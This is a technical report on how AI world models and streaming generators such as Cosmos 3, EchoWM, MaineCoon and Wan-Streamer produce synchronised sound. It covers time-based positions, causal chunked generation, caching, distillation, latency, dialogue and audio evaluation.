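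The solution is to number video and sound tokens by time instead of by their order. NVIDIA places each token on a common time axis where every second has a length of 6, because the video encoder turns 24 frames into six steps. Each video step therefore moves the position forward by 1, and each sound latent moves it forward by 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24.

| Time in the world | Frames so far | Sound latents so far | Shared position |
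|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 24 | 25 | 6 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 1,500 | 360 |
| 2 minutes | 2,880 | 3,000 | 720 |

The closing door and its slam now both have position 360, and no sound is left over at the end.

Before comparing queries and keys, the network rotates each of them by angles that depend on the token's position. The result then depends on how far apart two tokens are in time, so the network can learn to match the slam to the closing door when the two occur close together. Frames and sound latents don't have to line up one to one. The eighth frame, for example, begins during the eighth sound latent and ends during the ninth, and the network can use both.

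A developer could also avoid the mismatch by choosing an encoder with 24 sound latents per second, but that would work only for video at 24 frames per second, and NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on video at rates from 10 to 30. Kandinsky Lab has a similar solution, which gives frame 30 of a 30-frame-per-second video the same position as frame 24 of a 24-frame-per-second video.

A shared clock does not guarantee good sound over two minutes. Cosmos 3's training clips had at most 400 frames, or about 17 seconds at 24 frames per second, and Kandinsky 6.0 generates only five seconds at a time. The picture and sound positions would still line up in a longer world, but a network that was never trained on such long clips may not use them well.

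### What the training clips teach

A shared clock is of little use if the training clips have the wrong sounds, such as the narration and background music laid over much web video. NVIDIA accepted such sounds in the first stage of training, for which it had 138.9 million clips with usable sound, because it wanted as much variety as possible. For the next stage it selected 18.8 million clips and cleaned them:

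- **Speech.** Software separated the voices from the other sounds and checked them against the lips on the screen. If they matched, the clip went into a collection of 6 million speech clips. In the other 12.8 million, NVIDIA removed any substantial speech.
- **Music.** If music took up at least a tenth of a clip, another model checked whether the picture showed an instrument. If it didn't, NVIDIA removed the music.

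The second rule uses training to get the result that Google's saxophone prompt describes in words. The first rule may cause a problem in an explorable world. If the user turns away from a character who is talking, the voice should continue, but NVIDIA's cleaned clips contain hardly any voices without a visible face. The model would have to rely on what it learned from the messier clips in the first stage.

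In this second stage, clips with sound made up 8% of the training mixture and clips with recorded actions made up 25%, but none of the categories NVIDIA lists combines the two. Cosmos 3 could therefore learn how a movement changes the picture and what the picture should sound like, but not directly what a movement sounds like. Inferring the sound from the picture may be good enough for a footstep. It helps less when the action is barely visible, such as when a user in a first-person view lands after a jump with their feet out of the picture.

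Kandinsky Lab used its data in a different order. It first trained the audio stream on 40 million soundtracks without pictures, each 5 to 20 seconds long. It then trained jointly on 7 million clips with pictures and sound, filtered for how well the two were synchronised. About a quarter of these clips showed no faces. This order makes good use of the data because well-synchronised clips are scarce, and the model can learn sounds such as rain without them.

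### How well the two designs work

The published results show that joint generation works, but they don't prove that it is better than adding the sound afterwards. The closest to a direct test is Google's evaluation of Veo 3, in which human judges compared its clips with those of several competitors, including a combination of Kling 2.0 for the pictures and MMAudio for the sound. Google reported that Veo 3 did best on overall preference. But the judges may have preferred Veo 3 for its pictures, so the result is weak evidence about the sound.

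On NVIDIA's overall audio score, the 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 reached 7.34 and the 64-billion-parameter version 7.31, slightly below the 7.45 of Google's Veo 3.1. The larger version scored slightly higher than the smaller one on video, but not on audio.

In an automatic test, the larger version of Kandinsky 6.0 synchronised sound and pictures more closely than LTX 2.5, another joint generator, with a timing error of 0.40 against 0.52. These figures are not comparable with SpecMaskFoley's 0.65 seconds, which came from a different test. When people compared the two models, however, they rated many pairs as equal and otherwise tended to prefer LTX 2.5's synchronisation, though they preferred Kandinsky's speech. Against Veo 3.1 Fast, Kandinsky lost on both synchronisation and overall audio quality.

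None of this runs close to fast enough for a live world. On an H100, the larger Kandinsky model takes 351.5 seconds to generate a five-second clip at standard resolution. Distillation cuts this to 87.8 seconds, and the distilled version of the smaller model takes 31.2 seconds, still about six times the clip's length. Kandinsky 6.0 and Cosmos 3 also generate the whole clip at once, whereas Genie 4 has to generate its sound causally, before the user's next move.

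## How can the sound keep up when the user can change the scene at any moment?

A live world needs a generator that uses only what has already happened and produces its output in pieces of a second or less, at least as fast as they play. NVIDIA, whose FlashDreams software runs world models live, describes this as a persistent session in which the system starts once, then repeatedly advances the world as new input arrives. Developers usually build such a generator by converting one that makes finished clips. The methods below come from other developers' systems and may differ from Google's.

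### Why a clip generator fails

A clip generator uses later events to shape earlier ones, which is impossible when the user can still change what happens. Making a clip in advance would also take away the user's control while it plays. As *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains, a new action changes only what the model has not yet generated. If the next five seconds already exist, the user's action has no effect until they have played.

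The method is also too slow. *OmniForcing* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LTX-2, an openly available joint generator, took 197 seconds to make a five-second clip. Each token can draw on every other token in the clip, so doubling the clip's length roughly quadruples the attention computation, which the model repeats at every denoising step.

Speed alone would not solve the problem. In a test in *MaineCoon* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a distilled version of LTX-2's successor reached 20.7 frames per second, close to live speed. But it generates the whole clip at once, so no frame of a 20-second clip is final until the whole clip is finished, which takes more than 20 seconds.

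### Causal attention in chunks

The conversion starts with a *mask*, a table that determines which tokens can use information from which others. The mask divides the clip into chunks. Tokens can draw on everything in their own chunk and in earlier chunks, but on nothing later. In symbols, the probability of a whole sequence becomes a product of one-chunk predictions:

$$p(B_0,\dots,B_K \mid c) = p(B_0 \mid c)\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(B_k \mid B_{<k},\, c)$$

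Here $B_k$ is the picture and sound of chunk $k$, $B_{<k}$ is everything before it, and $c$ is the text prompt. In EchoWM, Zhang and colleagues' world model with sound, the condition also includes the user's movements through the current chunk.

The mask also has to cover the exchange between pictures and sound. If sound tokens could draw on later pictures, the model would learn in training to time a crash using frames that won't exist yet in live use. Su and colleagues therefore apply the mask within the pictures, within the sound, and in both directions between them.

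Chunk length depends partly on the encoders. LTX-2 has 3 picture latents and 25 sound latents per second, so one second is the shortest chunk with a whole number of both, and Su and colleagues chose that length. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) describes a system whose picture encoder needs chunks in multiples of 17 frames. At 24 frames per second, 17 frames last as long as 28⅓ of the system's sound latents. To keep rounding errors from adding up, the system calculates the sound position from the total number of frames since the start, so the error never exceeds a third of a latent.

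Sound also made the conversion unstable. In OmniForcing, a one-second chunk has 1,152 picture tokens but only 25 sound tokens. Attention gives each token weights that add up to one, spread over the tokens it can draw on. Early in a causal sequence, a sound token has very few to draw on, so nearly all the weight can land on one of them. Small changes then caused huge swings in the training signal, and training broke down.

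Su and colleagues solved this by adding 16 learned sound tokens that are always visible and have no position in time, which gives the early sound tokens something else to draw on. Training still failed with one or two extra tokens but was stable with four or more. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026), a paper on a talking-avatar system, describes another solution, a conversion in stages that needs no extra tokens.

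### Storing the past

Generating the hundredth chunk requires information from the 99 before it. Recomputing it every time would make each chunk slower to generate than the last. Live systems therefore keep a *KV cache*, a store of the keys and values that attention has already computed for finished chunks. The model processes only the new chunk and reads the rest from the cache.

The cache would also grow without limit, so developers discard part of it. EchoWM keeps the start of the session and the most recent stretch. The model's download page, Echo-Team's *Echo-WM*, lists the live version's settings as 7 picture latents from the start, a recent window of 19, and chunks of 3. Each latent covers about eight frames, so at 24 frames per second the model keeps roughly the first two seconds and the last six.

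A fountain that the user passed half a minute ago is in neither part. Traces of it may survive because each stored state already contains information from earlier ones, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But they also list drift in audio, geometry and identity among the model's limitations.

### Fewer denoising steps

Even with a mask and a cache, dozens of denoising passes per chunk would be far too slow. *StreamEgo* (2026) describes a system that converts video of a person into silent video from that person's point of view. Its original 50-step model produced 0.97 frames per second, so a 1.375-second chunk would have taken about 34 seconds. MaineCoon and the live version of EchoWM need only four steps because they were distilled.

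All three of the joint systems discussed here use *distribution matching distillation*. The fast model, or student, generates a chunk, and the training procedure adds noise to it. A frozen copy of a slow model then estimates how to change the noisy chunk to make it more typical of the slow model's output. A second network estimates how to make it more typical of the student's current output. The training procedure uses the difference between the two estimates to update the student. The student learns to produce clips of the same general kind as the slow model's, without having to copy any particular clip.

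Developers disagree on whether to distill a model before or after making it causal. Su and colleagues distilled theirs first, while it could still use the whole clip, whereas Zhang and colleagues made theirs causal first. The two projects differ in too many other ways for their results to show which order is better.

### Training on the model's own output

Drift affects sound as well as pictures. A voice that sounds slightly metallic in one chunk may sound like a different person a minute later. A model trained only on real recordings has never had to correct such flaws. According to Su and colleagues, generating pictures and sound together adds another risk, because errors in the two can reinforce each other until they are no longer synchronised.

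The remedy is to include such flaws in training. For MaineCoon, Bai and colleagues took real past chunks, added some noise and had the model clean them up in a single step, which left errors typical of the model. They then trained it on a mixture of real and degraded histories:

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{real}} + \rho\,L_{\text{own}}$$

$L_{\text{real}}$ is the prediction error after a real history, $L_{\text{own}}$ is the error after a degraded one, and $\rho$ is the share of degraded histories, which rises during training. The target is the real next chunk in both cases, so the model learns to recover from a degraded history instead of continuing its flaws.

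During training, EchoWM generates long sequences in several segments, each starting from the last frame of the one before. Later segments therefore contain the kind of errors that accumulate in a long session, and the training procedure corrects every segment.

MaineCoon also corrects drift while it runs. Before caching a finished chunk, it adjusts the chunk's overall statistics towards those from the start of the scene, more gently for sound than for pictures. The viewer receives the uncorrected chunk, but the next chunk builds on the corrected copy. Bai and colleagues report a 45-minute stream with no measurable degradation, from a model trained on clips of about 20 seconds. Their automatic monitor checks the pictures for changes in colour, identity and clothing, so the result is better evidence for stable pictures than for stable sound.

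### Three systems from 2026

OmniForcing, MaineCoon and EchoWM all build on versions of LTX-2 and generate pictures and sound together in causal chunks, but only EchoWM lets a user move through a world.

| | OmniForcing | MaineCoon | EchoWM, live version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Parameters | 19 billion | 22 billion | Built on a 22-billion-parameter model |
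| Chunk | 1 second | 16 or 48 frames | 24 frames |
| Hardware | One graphics processor, type not given | One H100 | No speed test found |
| Frames per second | About 25, at 480p | 31 or 47.5, at 480p | No figure found |
| User control | Text prompt at the start | Typed instructions during the stream | Movement and camera |

OmniForcing cut the time to generate a five-second clip from 197 seconds to 5.7, with the first chunk ready after about 0.7 seconds. Quality fell modestly. An automatic measure of timing error rose from 0.384 to 0.392, and a score for how well the content of the sound matches the pictures fell from 0.318 to 0.269. Su and colleagues attribute these losses to the model being unable to see what comes later in the clip. The model is barely fast enough for video that plays at 24 frames per second. It streams a video from one prompt, and the user can't intervene.

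**MaineCoon** streams videos of people in the style of social media. Most of its training data shows a single person talking to the camera, because Bai and colleagues filtered out scenery, animals and off-screen narration. Viewers can type instructions, which a separate language model works into the next prompt, but they can't walk around. In the team's own benchmark, MaineCoon had the highest audio quality score of the eight systems. It scored 0.334 on the timing of sound and picture, below the 0.412 of Ovi, a clip generator that ran at only 0.58 frames per second.

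MaineCoon reaches its top speed of 47.5 frames per second only with 48-frame chunks, which take about a second each to generate. A 16-frame chunk takes about half a second at 31 frames per second, so the slower setting can respond sooner. Bai and colleagues report that the longer chunks caused no visible loss of quality, but they don't mention the effect on sound.

**EchoWM** converts key presses into a camera path and feeds this path only to the picture side of the model. Movement affects the sound side through the exchange between the two sides, so the sound of a footstep depends on what the pictures show. Zhang and colleagues did not train a direct link from action to sound, and they do not claim to have one.

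Their four-step live version averaged 81.0 out of 100 on a navigation test, close to the slower original's 81.7. But its consistency score fell from 89.8 to 77.5, and the test did not cover sound. Neither the paper nor the download page gives a frame rate. Echo-Team's *Echo-WM Flash*, a second download page, includes an example in which the user specifies every movement in advance (four turns to the right), so it doesn't show how the model would handle live key presses.

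Among silent world models, *DreamX-World 1.0* reports up to 16 frames per second on eight RTX 5090 graphics cards, and *ABot-World-0* (2026) reports the same rate on one. There is no published evidence that any of these systems combines free movement, generated sound and live speed, the combination Google advertises for Genie 4.

### How long the user waits

Suppose a system works in chunks of 12 frames. At 24 frames per second, it starts a new chunk every half second. If the user presses a key to slam a door just before a chunk starts, that chunk can include the slam. If the press comes just after, the slam has to wait almost half a second for the next chunk.

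In this example, the system then takes 0.3 seconds to compute the chunk and turn it into pixels and a waveform. Finally, the chunk waits for 0.2 seconds in a *buffer*, a store of finished material that protects playback against delays. These two figures are invented.

| | Key press just before a chunk starts | Key press just after a chunk starts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next chunk | 0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
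| Computation and decoding | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Playback buffer | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| **Delay before the slam begins** | **0.5 seconds** | **1 second** |

If key presses come at random moments, the average delay is 0.75 seconds. This assumes that the slam begins at the start of its chunk and excludes network delay between the user and the data centre. The video runs at 24 frames per second throughout, so a high frame rate doesn't prove that a system responds quickly.

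Published figures show the same gap between frame rate and delay. *ABot-World-0* reports 1.2 seconds from a key press to the first frame that responds to it, even though the system runs at 16 frames per second. In *StreamEgo*, every stage finishes within the 1.375 seconds that a chunk lasts, so the output can play continuously, but the total delay is two chunks, or 2.75 seconds. *Duo* (2026) describes a system that responds to the user's voice and camera. It takes 0.71 seconds to collect 17 frames of input, then another 0.09 to 0.16 seconds to compute a response before it generates any sound or pictures.

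Shorter chunks reduce the wait but use the hardware less efficiently. *No Distillation Needed* (2026) presents a system for animating talking heads. Working one frame at a time, its generator has a latency of 43 milliseconds and runs 12 times faster than real time. With one-second blocks, it runs 235 times faster than real time, but the latency rises to a second. A world model could not reach such speeds, because generating a world is a much larger task than animating a head.

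A generator that runs faster than playback creates a different problem, because finished material builds up in a buffer. The buffer covers brief slowdowns, and MaineCoon uses it to find faults before they reach the screen. But a new prompt can't change material already in the buffer, so each buffered second delays the response by a second. MaineCoon therefore slows down when the buffer grows too long and speeds up when it gets too short. It also finishes the current spoken line before moving to a new prompt. These delays are more acceptable in a talk show than when a door should slam as soon as the user presses a key.

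### Why sound is less forgiving than pictures

When a chunk of video arrives late, the screen can keep showing the last frame, but a late chunk of audio leaves a gap in the sound. At 48 kHz, a 50-millisecond delay means 2,400 missing samples, enough to interrupt a word or a note, often with a click at each end of the gap where the waveform jumps. A larger buffer makes gaps rarer but slows every response.

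Clicks can occur even when every chunk is on time. If a system decodes each chunk separately, one waveform might end at 0.3 and the next begin at −0.2. With half-second chunks, these jumps could produce a steady tick twice a second. Bai and colleagues avoid this by reconstructing each chunk to match the result of decoding the whole recording at once.

Sound already in the buffer was generated before the change. Suppose a user stands beside a waterfall and types that it freezes. Another half second of roaring may be waiting to play. The system can let it play and respond late, or discard it and cut the roar off abruptly. A short fade would hide the cut, but the system would also have to discard the matching pictures, or the user would see water still falling in silence. Turning the camera causes a similar problem in stereo. If the pictures respond before the sound does, the user still hears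 a river on the left after it has moved to the right of the screen.

The system can't clear all the sound whenever the scene changes, because some sounds should continue. A struck bell rings for several seconds, across many half-second chunks, and should keep ringing when the user turns away. If the user walks into another room, the ringing should become muffled instead of stopping. The model therefore has to determine which sounds continue, change or end, while a new picture mostly has to show what is in view now.

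### Music

Music is harder still because its structure extends far beyond one chunk. At 120 beats per minute, a 12-frame chunk lasts one beat, so a four-beat bar takes four chunks and an eight-bar phrase takes 32, or 16 seconds. A cache like EchoWM's, which keeps the first two seconds and the last six, would hold the opening bar and the latest three. That is probably enough to keep the beat and the instruments steady, but not to repeat a melody from 20 seconds ago.

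A causal model also can't prepare an ending. A composer who knows that a scene lasts 40 seconds can build towards its final moment. In an explorable world, the user may start a fight in the middle of a phrase or stand still for a minute. Conventional games often handle this by looping recorded sections of music and waiting for the end of a bar before switching. At 120 beats per minute, the wait is at most two seconds. That would be far too long for a slamming door, but in music it can sound more natural than an immediate change.

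A world model could divide the work similarly, with a slower planner choosing the key, tempo and current section and passing them to the generator with each chunk. MaineCoon already has a planner for stories, which keeps a record of earlier lines and writes a new prompt, including the ambient sound, for each part of the scene. Bai and colleagues don't describe a musical plan, though. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which plans the next steps in Genie 4, could in principle plan the music too, but Google hasn't said it does.

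The published tests give little evidence of how well any of this works. OmniForcing's speed test used five-second clips, long enough for only two and a half bars of music at 120 beats per minute. MaineCoon's benchmark includes 100 music and singing prompts, each for a 20-second clip in which the prompt changes halfway through, but its scores don't measure whether a melody returns or a phrase finishes. Zhang and colleagues show examples from EchoWM with orchestral and choral accompaniment but don't test their musical structure.

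## How do characters in a generated world hold a conversation?

Suppose a user walks up to a fruit stall in a generated market and asks the price of the plums. The system has to produce a sensible answer and have the seller say it, not the customer beside her. The seller has to sound the same as she did a minute ago, and her lips and hands have to fit the words. She also has to start speaking at the right moment and stop if the user interrupts.

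Unlike a conventional game, a world model has no stored lines or voice recordings for a character, so it has to keep the character's words and voice consistent in some other way.

### What can go wrong

The seller's words in reply depend on the conversation so far, who she is and what is in view. If the last plums have just gone, she shouldn't quote a price for them.

If two stalls are in view and the user asks "How much are these?", the seller the user is facing should answer. A model that loses track of who is being addressed might move the wrong person's mouth, or both mouths. On the Genie 4 model page, Google lists complex interactions between users and "multiple independent agents" among the limitations, so conversations with several characters are probably less reliable than those with one.

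If a model only continues recent sound, a character's voice can change after a silence. EchoWM's live version, for example, keeps only the start and the last few seconds of a session. If the seller speaks after 20 seconds and again after 50, her first line is no longer in the cache when she speaks again, and the model might well give her a different voice of the same general type.

**Lips and gestures.** People close their lips to pronounce *p*, *b* and *m*, so a seller who says "plums" with her mouth open looks dubbed. Gestures need less precise timing, but they can still contradict the words, as when she says "plums" while pointing at the pears.

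In everyday conversation, people often reply within about a fifth of a second because they predict when the other person will finish. A computer that waits for silence instead will interrupt people who pause to think, unless it waits so long that it seems slow. Typing makes this easier because the Enter key marks the end of the user's turn, but the character has nothing to respond to until then. At 40 words a minute, a ten-word question takes 15 seconds to type, which is an eighth of a two-minute session.

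### The guiding agent in Genie 4

Google has described one component that could help with several of these tasks. According to Gangwar, Gemini 3.8 Flash acts as a "guiding agent" for prompts that involve complex events. It divides the goal into smaller steps, monitors the scene during generation to keep those steps on track, and adjusts the remaining steps if the user asks for an unplanned change.

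For example, a user might type that a thief steals an apple and the seller catches him. The guiding agent could divide this into the thief's approach, the theft, the seller's shout and the chase. If the thief's hand misses the apple, the agent should repeat that step before the seller shouts. If the user then types that a cart blocks the alley, the agent needs to plan a new route for the chase. Google hasn't published the format of these plans or how often the agent checks the scene.

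Gemini 3.8 Flash is capable of writing the characters' lines, but no source found for this report shows that it does. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), lists text, images, audio and video as inputs but only text as output, so another model would have to voice any answer it wrote for the seller. That model is probably Genie 4 itself, because Google's model page gives talking characters as an example of "natively generated audio".

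The agent might send Genie 4 the exact words, or only an outline such as "the seller refuses to lower the price". In Google's robotics experiment, another Gemini model sent its plan to Genie 4 as text captions, which could contain either. Genie 4 might also produce the dialogue on its own. That would avoid waiting for a second model, but the seller might then be more likely to contradict herself or talk fluent nonsense. MaineCoon, the streaming system from the previous section, uses a separate language model to write its prompts, so splitting the work between two models is at least practical.

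The sources don't show that users can speak aloud to Genie 4's characters. In Google's recordings, users typed. Gemini Omni Flash accepts audio files, according to Google, but processing an uploaded file is a different task from listening to someone during a live session. Genie 4 may not have inherited either ability.

### A published design: a world and a stream of events

*Video = World + Event Stream* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes all of these tasks. Wan-Streamer v0.3, from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, lets a user talk to a generated character who answers with live video and sound. The user can type, speak or appear on camera.

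The design separates what lasts from what changes. The lasting part, the *world*, has four settings for a conversation:

- the scene, meaning the surroundings and their layout
- the character's identity, appearance and personality
- the ambient sound
- the timbre of the character's voice, meaning the qualities that distinguish it from other voices

The system processes these settings once, before the conversation starts, and uses them throughout. This should help with the voice problem, since the model can still use the setting after a long silence. But a written description can't identify a voice precisely. One training example describes a woman who speaks English in a friendly, instructive tone, which fits millions of people. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the timbre setting can include a recording.

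Everything that changes belongs to the *event stream*. Each event has a time interval, a description and a label for the character involved, or a marker that it involves no character. In the market, the stream might contain these events:

| Time | Character | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0–4.2 seconds | Seller | Picks up a plum |
| 3.4–5.4 seconds | Seller | "These came in this morning" |
| 4.0–9.0 seconds | None | A cart rattles past |

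Events can overlap, as they do here. The labels also identify the speaker to the model, at least in training. The published conversations seem to involve only one generated character, so they don't test whether the model can keep several characters distinct.

Huang and colleagues first trained the model on a large collection of ordinary videos, each with a description of its world and a timed list of events. One example is game footage of a humanoid robot in a suburb, with footsteps and passing cars. Another shows a woman in a poultry pen, with clucking hens and crowing roosters. The model learned to predict the next event and how it would look and sound:

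$$p(e_1,\dots,e_K \mid W, x_1,\dots,x_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(e_k \mid W,\; x_{\le k},\; e_{<k})$$

This is the chain of causal predictions from the previous section, with events $e_k$ in place of chunks and the lasting world $W$ listed separately. During training, the input so far, $x_{\le k}$, is the earlier part of the video. In a conversation, it is what the user has typed, said and shown to the camera.

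The team then trained the model for conversation. Each time step lasts 160 milliseconds, or four frames at 25 frames per second. In each one, the system does the following:

1. It takes in the latest 160 milliseconds of the user's text, sound and video.
2. It continues a written script for the character. The script contains the words to speak and, in parentheses, what the character does, such as "(holds up a plum) These came in this morning."
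3. It generates sound and pictures together from the script, using flow matching.
4. It adds the result to the history for the next step.

The voice and lips are less likely to fall out of sync because they follow the same script and the model refines them together. Speech and actions also share one sequence, so the model can learn that the seller should pick up the plum before she says "this one". The actions can be anything the model can describe in words, whereas a user exploring a world usually has a few keys for movement.

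The system is *full-duplex*: both sides can send sound at once, as on a telephone. The character still receives the user's words while speaking, and can nod or look at the user while listening. The model learns the timing from examples, along with everything else, and has no separate rule for whose turn it is.

### How fast and how good is it?

Wan-Streamer v0.3 generates video at 640 by 368 pixels with a delay of about 200 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues allow another 350 milliseconds for the network connection in both directions, for a total of about 550 milliseconds.

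This is fast, but it measures how soon the character can begin to react, not how long a user waits for a sensible answer. Timing starts when the system has received a complete 160-millisecond piece of input, so a sound at the beginning of that piece has already waited 160 milliseconds. It stops when the corresponding piece of output is ready, even if that piece contains only a nod or continued silence.

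There is much less evidence for the quality of the conversations. From their own observations of generated conversations, Huang and colleagues report that the character's speech and actions stay synchronised, its actions suit the scene, and its appearance stays consistent. The paper has no scores for lip movements, voice consistency, turn-taking or memory, and no comparison with other systems by independent judges.

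The team also didn't test whether a user could walk around while talking. It says the same training could support navigation, but leaves that to future work. The results therefore don't show whether a character's voice would continue properly after the user turned away.

### Conversation without a world

Google has separate models for live spoken conversation. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented the latest two on 15 September 2026, six weeks before Genie 4. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* that they can speak 97 languages and switch between them mid-conversation. They can also keep talking while they reason or use other software, and can fill a pause with a phrase such as "let me check that".

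Results for an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, show why such phrases are useful. With extensive reasoning, the model scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, a test of 1,000 recordings with one question each, but took 2.98 seconds to respond, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. With minimal reasoning, it scored 70.5% and took 0.96 seconds. A character in a generated world could cover the same delay with an action, such as the seller turning over a few plums while a language model works out the price. Google hasn't said that Genie 4 does this.

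Longer conversations are harder than single questions. The model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Google DeepMind, 2026) also gives results for Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model follows instructions, remembers earlier remarks and stays consistent over several turns. With extensive reasoning, the model scored 36.1%, the best of the seven results listed. These figures date from March 2026, and newer models may do much better. But the gap between 95.9% on single questions and 36.1% over several turns suggests that a character who answers one question well may still lose track of a longer conversation.

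Google's voice models have several tools for taking turns. Users can interrupt them by speaking, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference*. Google Cloud says a feature called "proactive audio" goes beyond voice activity detection, which only registers whether someone is talking. In a real market, voice activity detection alone might silence the model whenever a passer-by spoke near the microphone.

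According to Google DeepMind's page about audio models, the models can also watch a camera or screen, with the user's permission, and speak without being asked when they have something useful to say about what they see. This is similar to a market seller remarking on the weather. However, Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies video input at one frame per second, which is enough to notice rain but could miss a quick wave of the hand between frames.

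The main difference from Genie 4 is that these models produce only speech and text, so there are no visuals for the voice to match. Google Cloud also lists a "live avatar" feature, which presumably adds a face, but no surroundings or objects for the character to interact with.

| | Wan-Streamer v0.3 | Gemini's live voice models | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How users communicate | Typing, speech and camera | Typing, speech and camera | Typing, in Google's recordings |
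| What the system generates | Video, speech and other sound | Speech and text | Video, speech and other sound |
| Exploring a world | Not tested | No | Yes |
| Source of the words | The model's own script | The voice model | Not disclosed |
| Delay | About 0.55 seconds before a reaction can begin | 0.96 to 2.98 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | No figure found |

The delays in the table measure different things, so they don't show that Wan-Streamer answers faster.

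Google also has a text-to-speech model, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, that can keep voices constant. It can create a voice from a description of its accent, age, pitch and texture. Google DeepMind recommends it for dialogue between two speakers and says it keeps intonation and pace steady from one sentence to the next. In principle, Gemini 3.8 Flash could write the seller's line, the speech model could voice it, and Genie 4 could generate matching lip movements. But the voice would then come from a separate system, which doesn't fit well with Google's description of Genie 4's audio as native.

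### Rain at the market

A hypothetical version of Huang and colleagues' system that also lets users explore shows how the tasks depend on each other. The seller is saying "These plums came in this morning, and they'll keep until Sunday." As she reaches the word "morning", the user types "it starts to rain" and presses Enter.

The system first has to work out what the user means. "It's raining" could be an instruction to change the weather or a remark to a seller. If the system treats it as a remark, the seller might agree that it's raining even though the sky is clear. A separate box for instructions would solve this. In Genie 4, Gemini probably interprets the sentence, since Hadsell and colleagues describe steering as "powered by Gemini models".

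If it is an instruction, the delay would be as follows. The table uses Wan-Streamer's published figures and assumes the same network allowance in each direction.

| Time after Enter | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.175 seconds | The instruction reaches the data centre |
| 0.175–0.335 seconds | The current 160-millisecond piece of input ends |
| 0.375–0.535 seconds | The first piece of video and sound with rain is ready |
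| 0.55–0.71 seconds | The user can see and hear the rain |

At an ordinary speaking rate, the seller says one or two more words in that time, even in the best case. The delay would be longer if a guiding agent had to revise its plan first, or if there were a buffer of finished material.

The seller's words could now be out of date. She can finish her sentence, which sounds natural if the rain is light, or break off and reach for a cover. If a separate language model has already sent the whole sentence, the generator may have no way to stop it. A planner that receives the instruction for rain before the generator has drawn any could also make the seller complain about the weather too early.

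A character's lip movements have to change when her words do. Suppose the seller breaks off before "Sunday" and says "Quick, the cover!" instead. If the system replaces the sound but keeps the old pictures, her mouth continues the sentence about the plums while she is heard talking about the cover. Wan-Streamer generates sound and pictures from one script, which should prevent this within each step. A system with a separate speech model would have to discard the sound and the pictures at exactly the same point.

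The woman's voice should get louder over the rain. When people raise their voices, they also change their pitch and stretch their vowels, and the model has to make those changes without making her sound like someone else. If the model generates speech and rain as a single soundtrack, a sudden hiss could cover some of her consonants or make her voice rougher.

The rain is the hardest part for this design because it starts as an event but then continues. Wan-Streamer's training data included events that involve no character, such as changes in the surroundings, so rain fits the format. But in the conversations Huang and colleagues describe, the stream contains only the character's own speech and actions. The system processes the ambient sound setting at the start, and in this example that setting describes a dry market. Once the rain begins, the model has to give more weight to a recent event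 than to that setting.

This should work while the start of the rain is still in the model's history. If the system later discards that part to save memory, the original setting remains, and the market might gradually become dry again. To prevent this, the system would need to update the world description when it starts to rain, but Huang and colleagues say the system loads that description once. The pictures and the sound could also change back at different times, so a user who returned to the stall a minute later might hear rain on the awning but see dry pavement beneath it.

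## How well does the sound fit the world, and how can that be tested?

Generated sound can be good in one respect and bad in another. Suppose a user walks into a courtyard where a woman is filling a tin bucket at a fountain and talking to a neighbour. The sound may be clean or full of hiss. The splash may come when the water hits the bucket or half a second later, and it may sound like water on tin or on sand. The woman's words may be clear or mumbled. When the user returns after a short walk, she and the fountain may or may not sound the same.

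Researchers measure these five qualities separately, mostly with automatic tests because human judges are slow and expensive. Each test has a weakness that matters in an explorable world.

### Sound quality

The usual measure is the *Fréchet audio distance*, which compares a large set of generated sounds with a large set of real recordings. A network trained to recognise sounds converts each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers. The measure then compares the average and the spread of these numbers in the two sets:

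$$\text{FAD} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages for the real and generated sounds, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the numbers vary together, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one number per sound, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in spreads. If the real sounds have an average of 5 and a spread of 2, and the generated ones have 6 and 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2, and a lower distance is better.

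The measure does not take the video into account, so shuffling the soundtracks of a thousand clips would not change the distance, even if a beach ended up with the noise of a railway station. VGGish, the network in the original version, also works on a single channel at 16,000 samples per second, so it loses all information about direction and everything above 8,000 cycles per second, including some of the brightness of clinking porcelain. Results also depend on the network and the reference recordings, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

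### Timing

Broadcasters have a standard for how far sound and picture can drift apart. Recommendation ITU-R BT.1359, from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives these average thresholds from tests with viewers:

| | Sound too early | Sound too late |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers start to notice | 45 milliseconds | 125 milliseconds |
| Viewers no longer accept it | 90 milliseconds | 185 milliseconds |

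People tolerate late sound better than early sound, probably because they are used to it. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel 34 metres, so people see a distant hammer strike before they hear it. At 24 frames per second, viewers start to notice sound when it is about one frame early or three frames late.

These limits come from television, where the viewer only watches. In a world model, the delay between a key press and its effect also matters. This delay is separate from the synchronisation of sound and picture, so a door can slam half a second after the key press and still be perfectly in sync with its sound.

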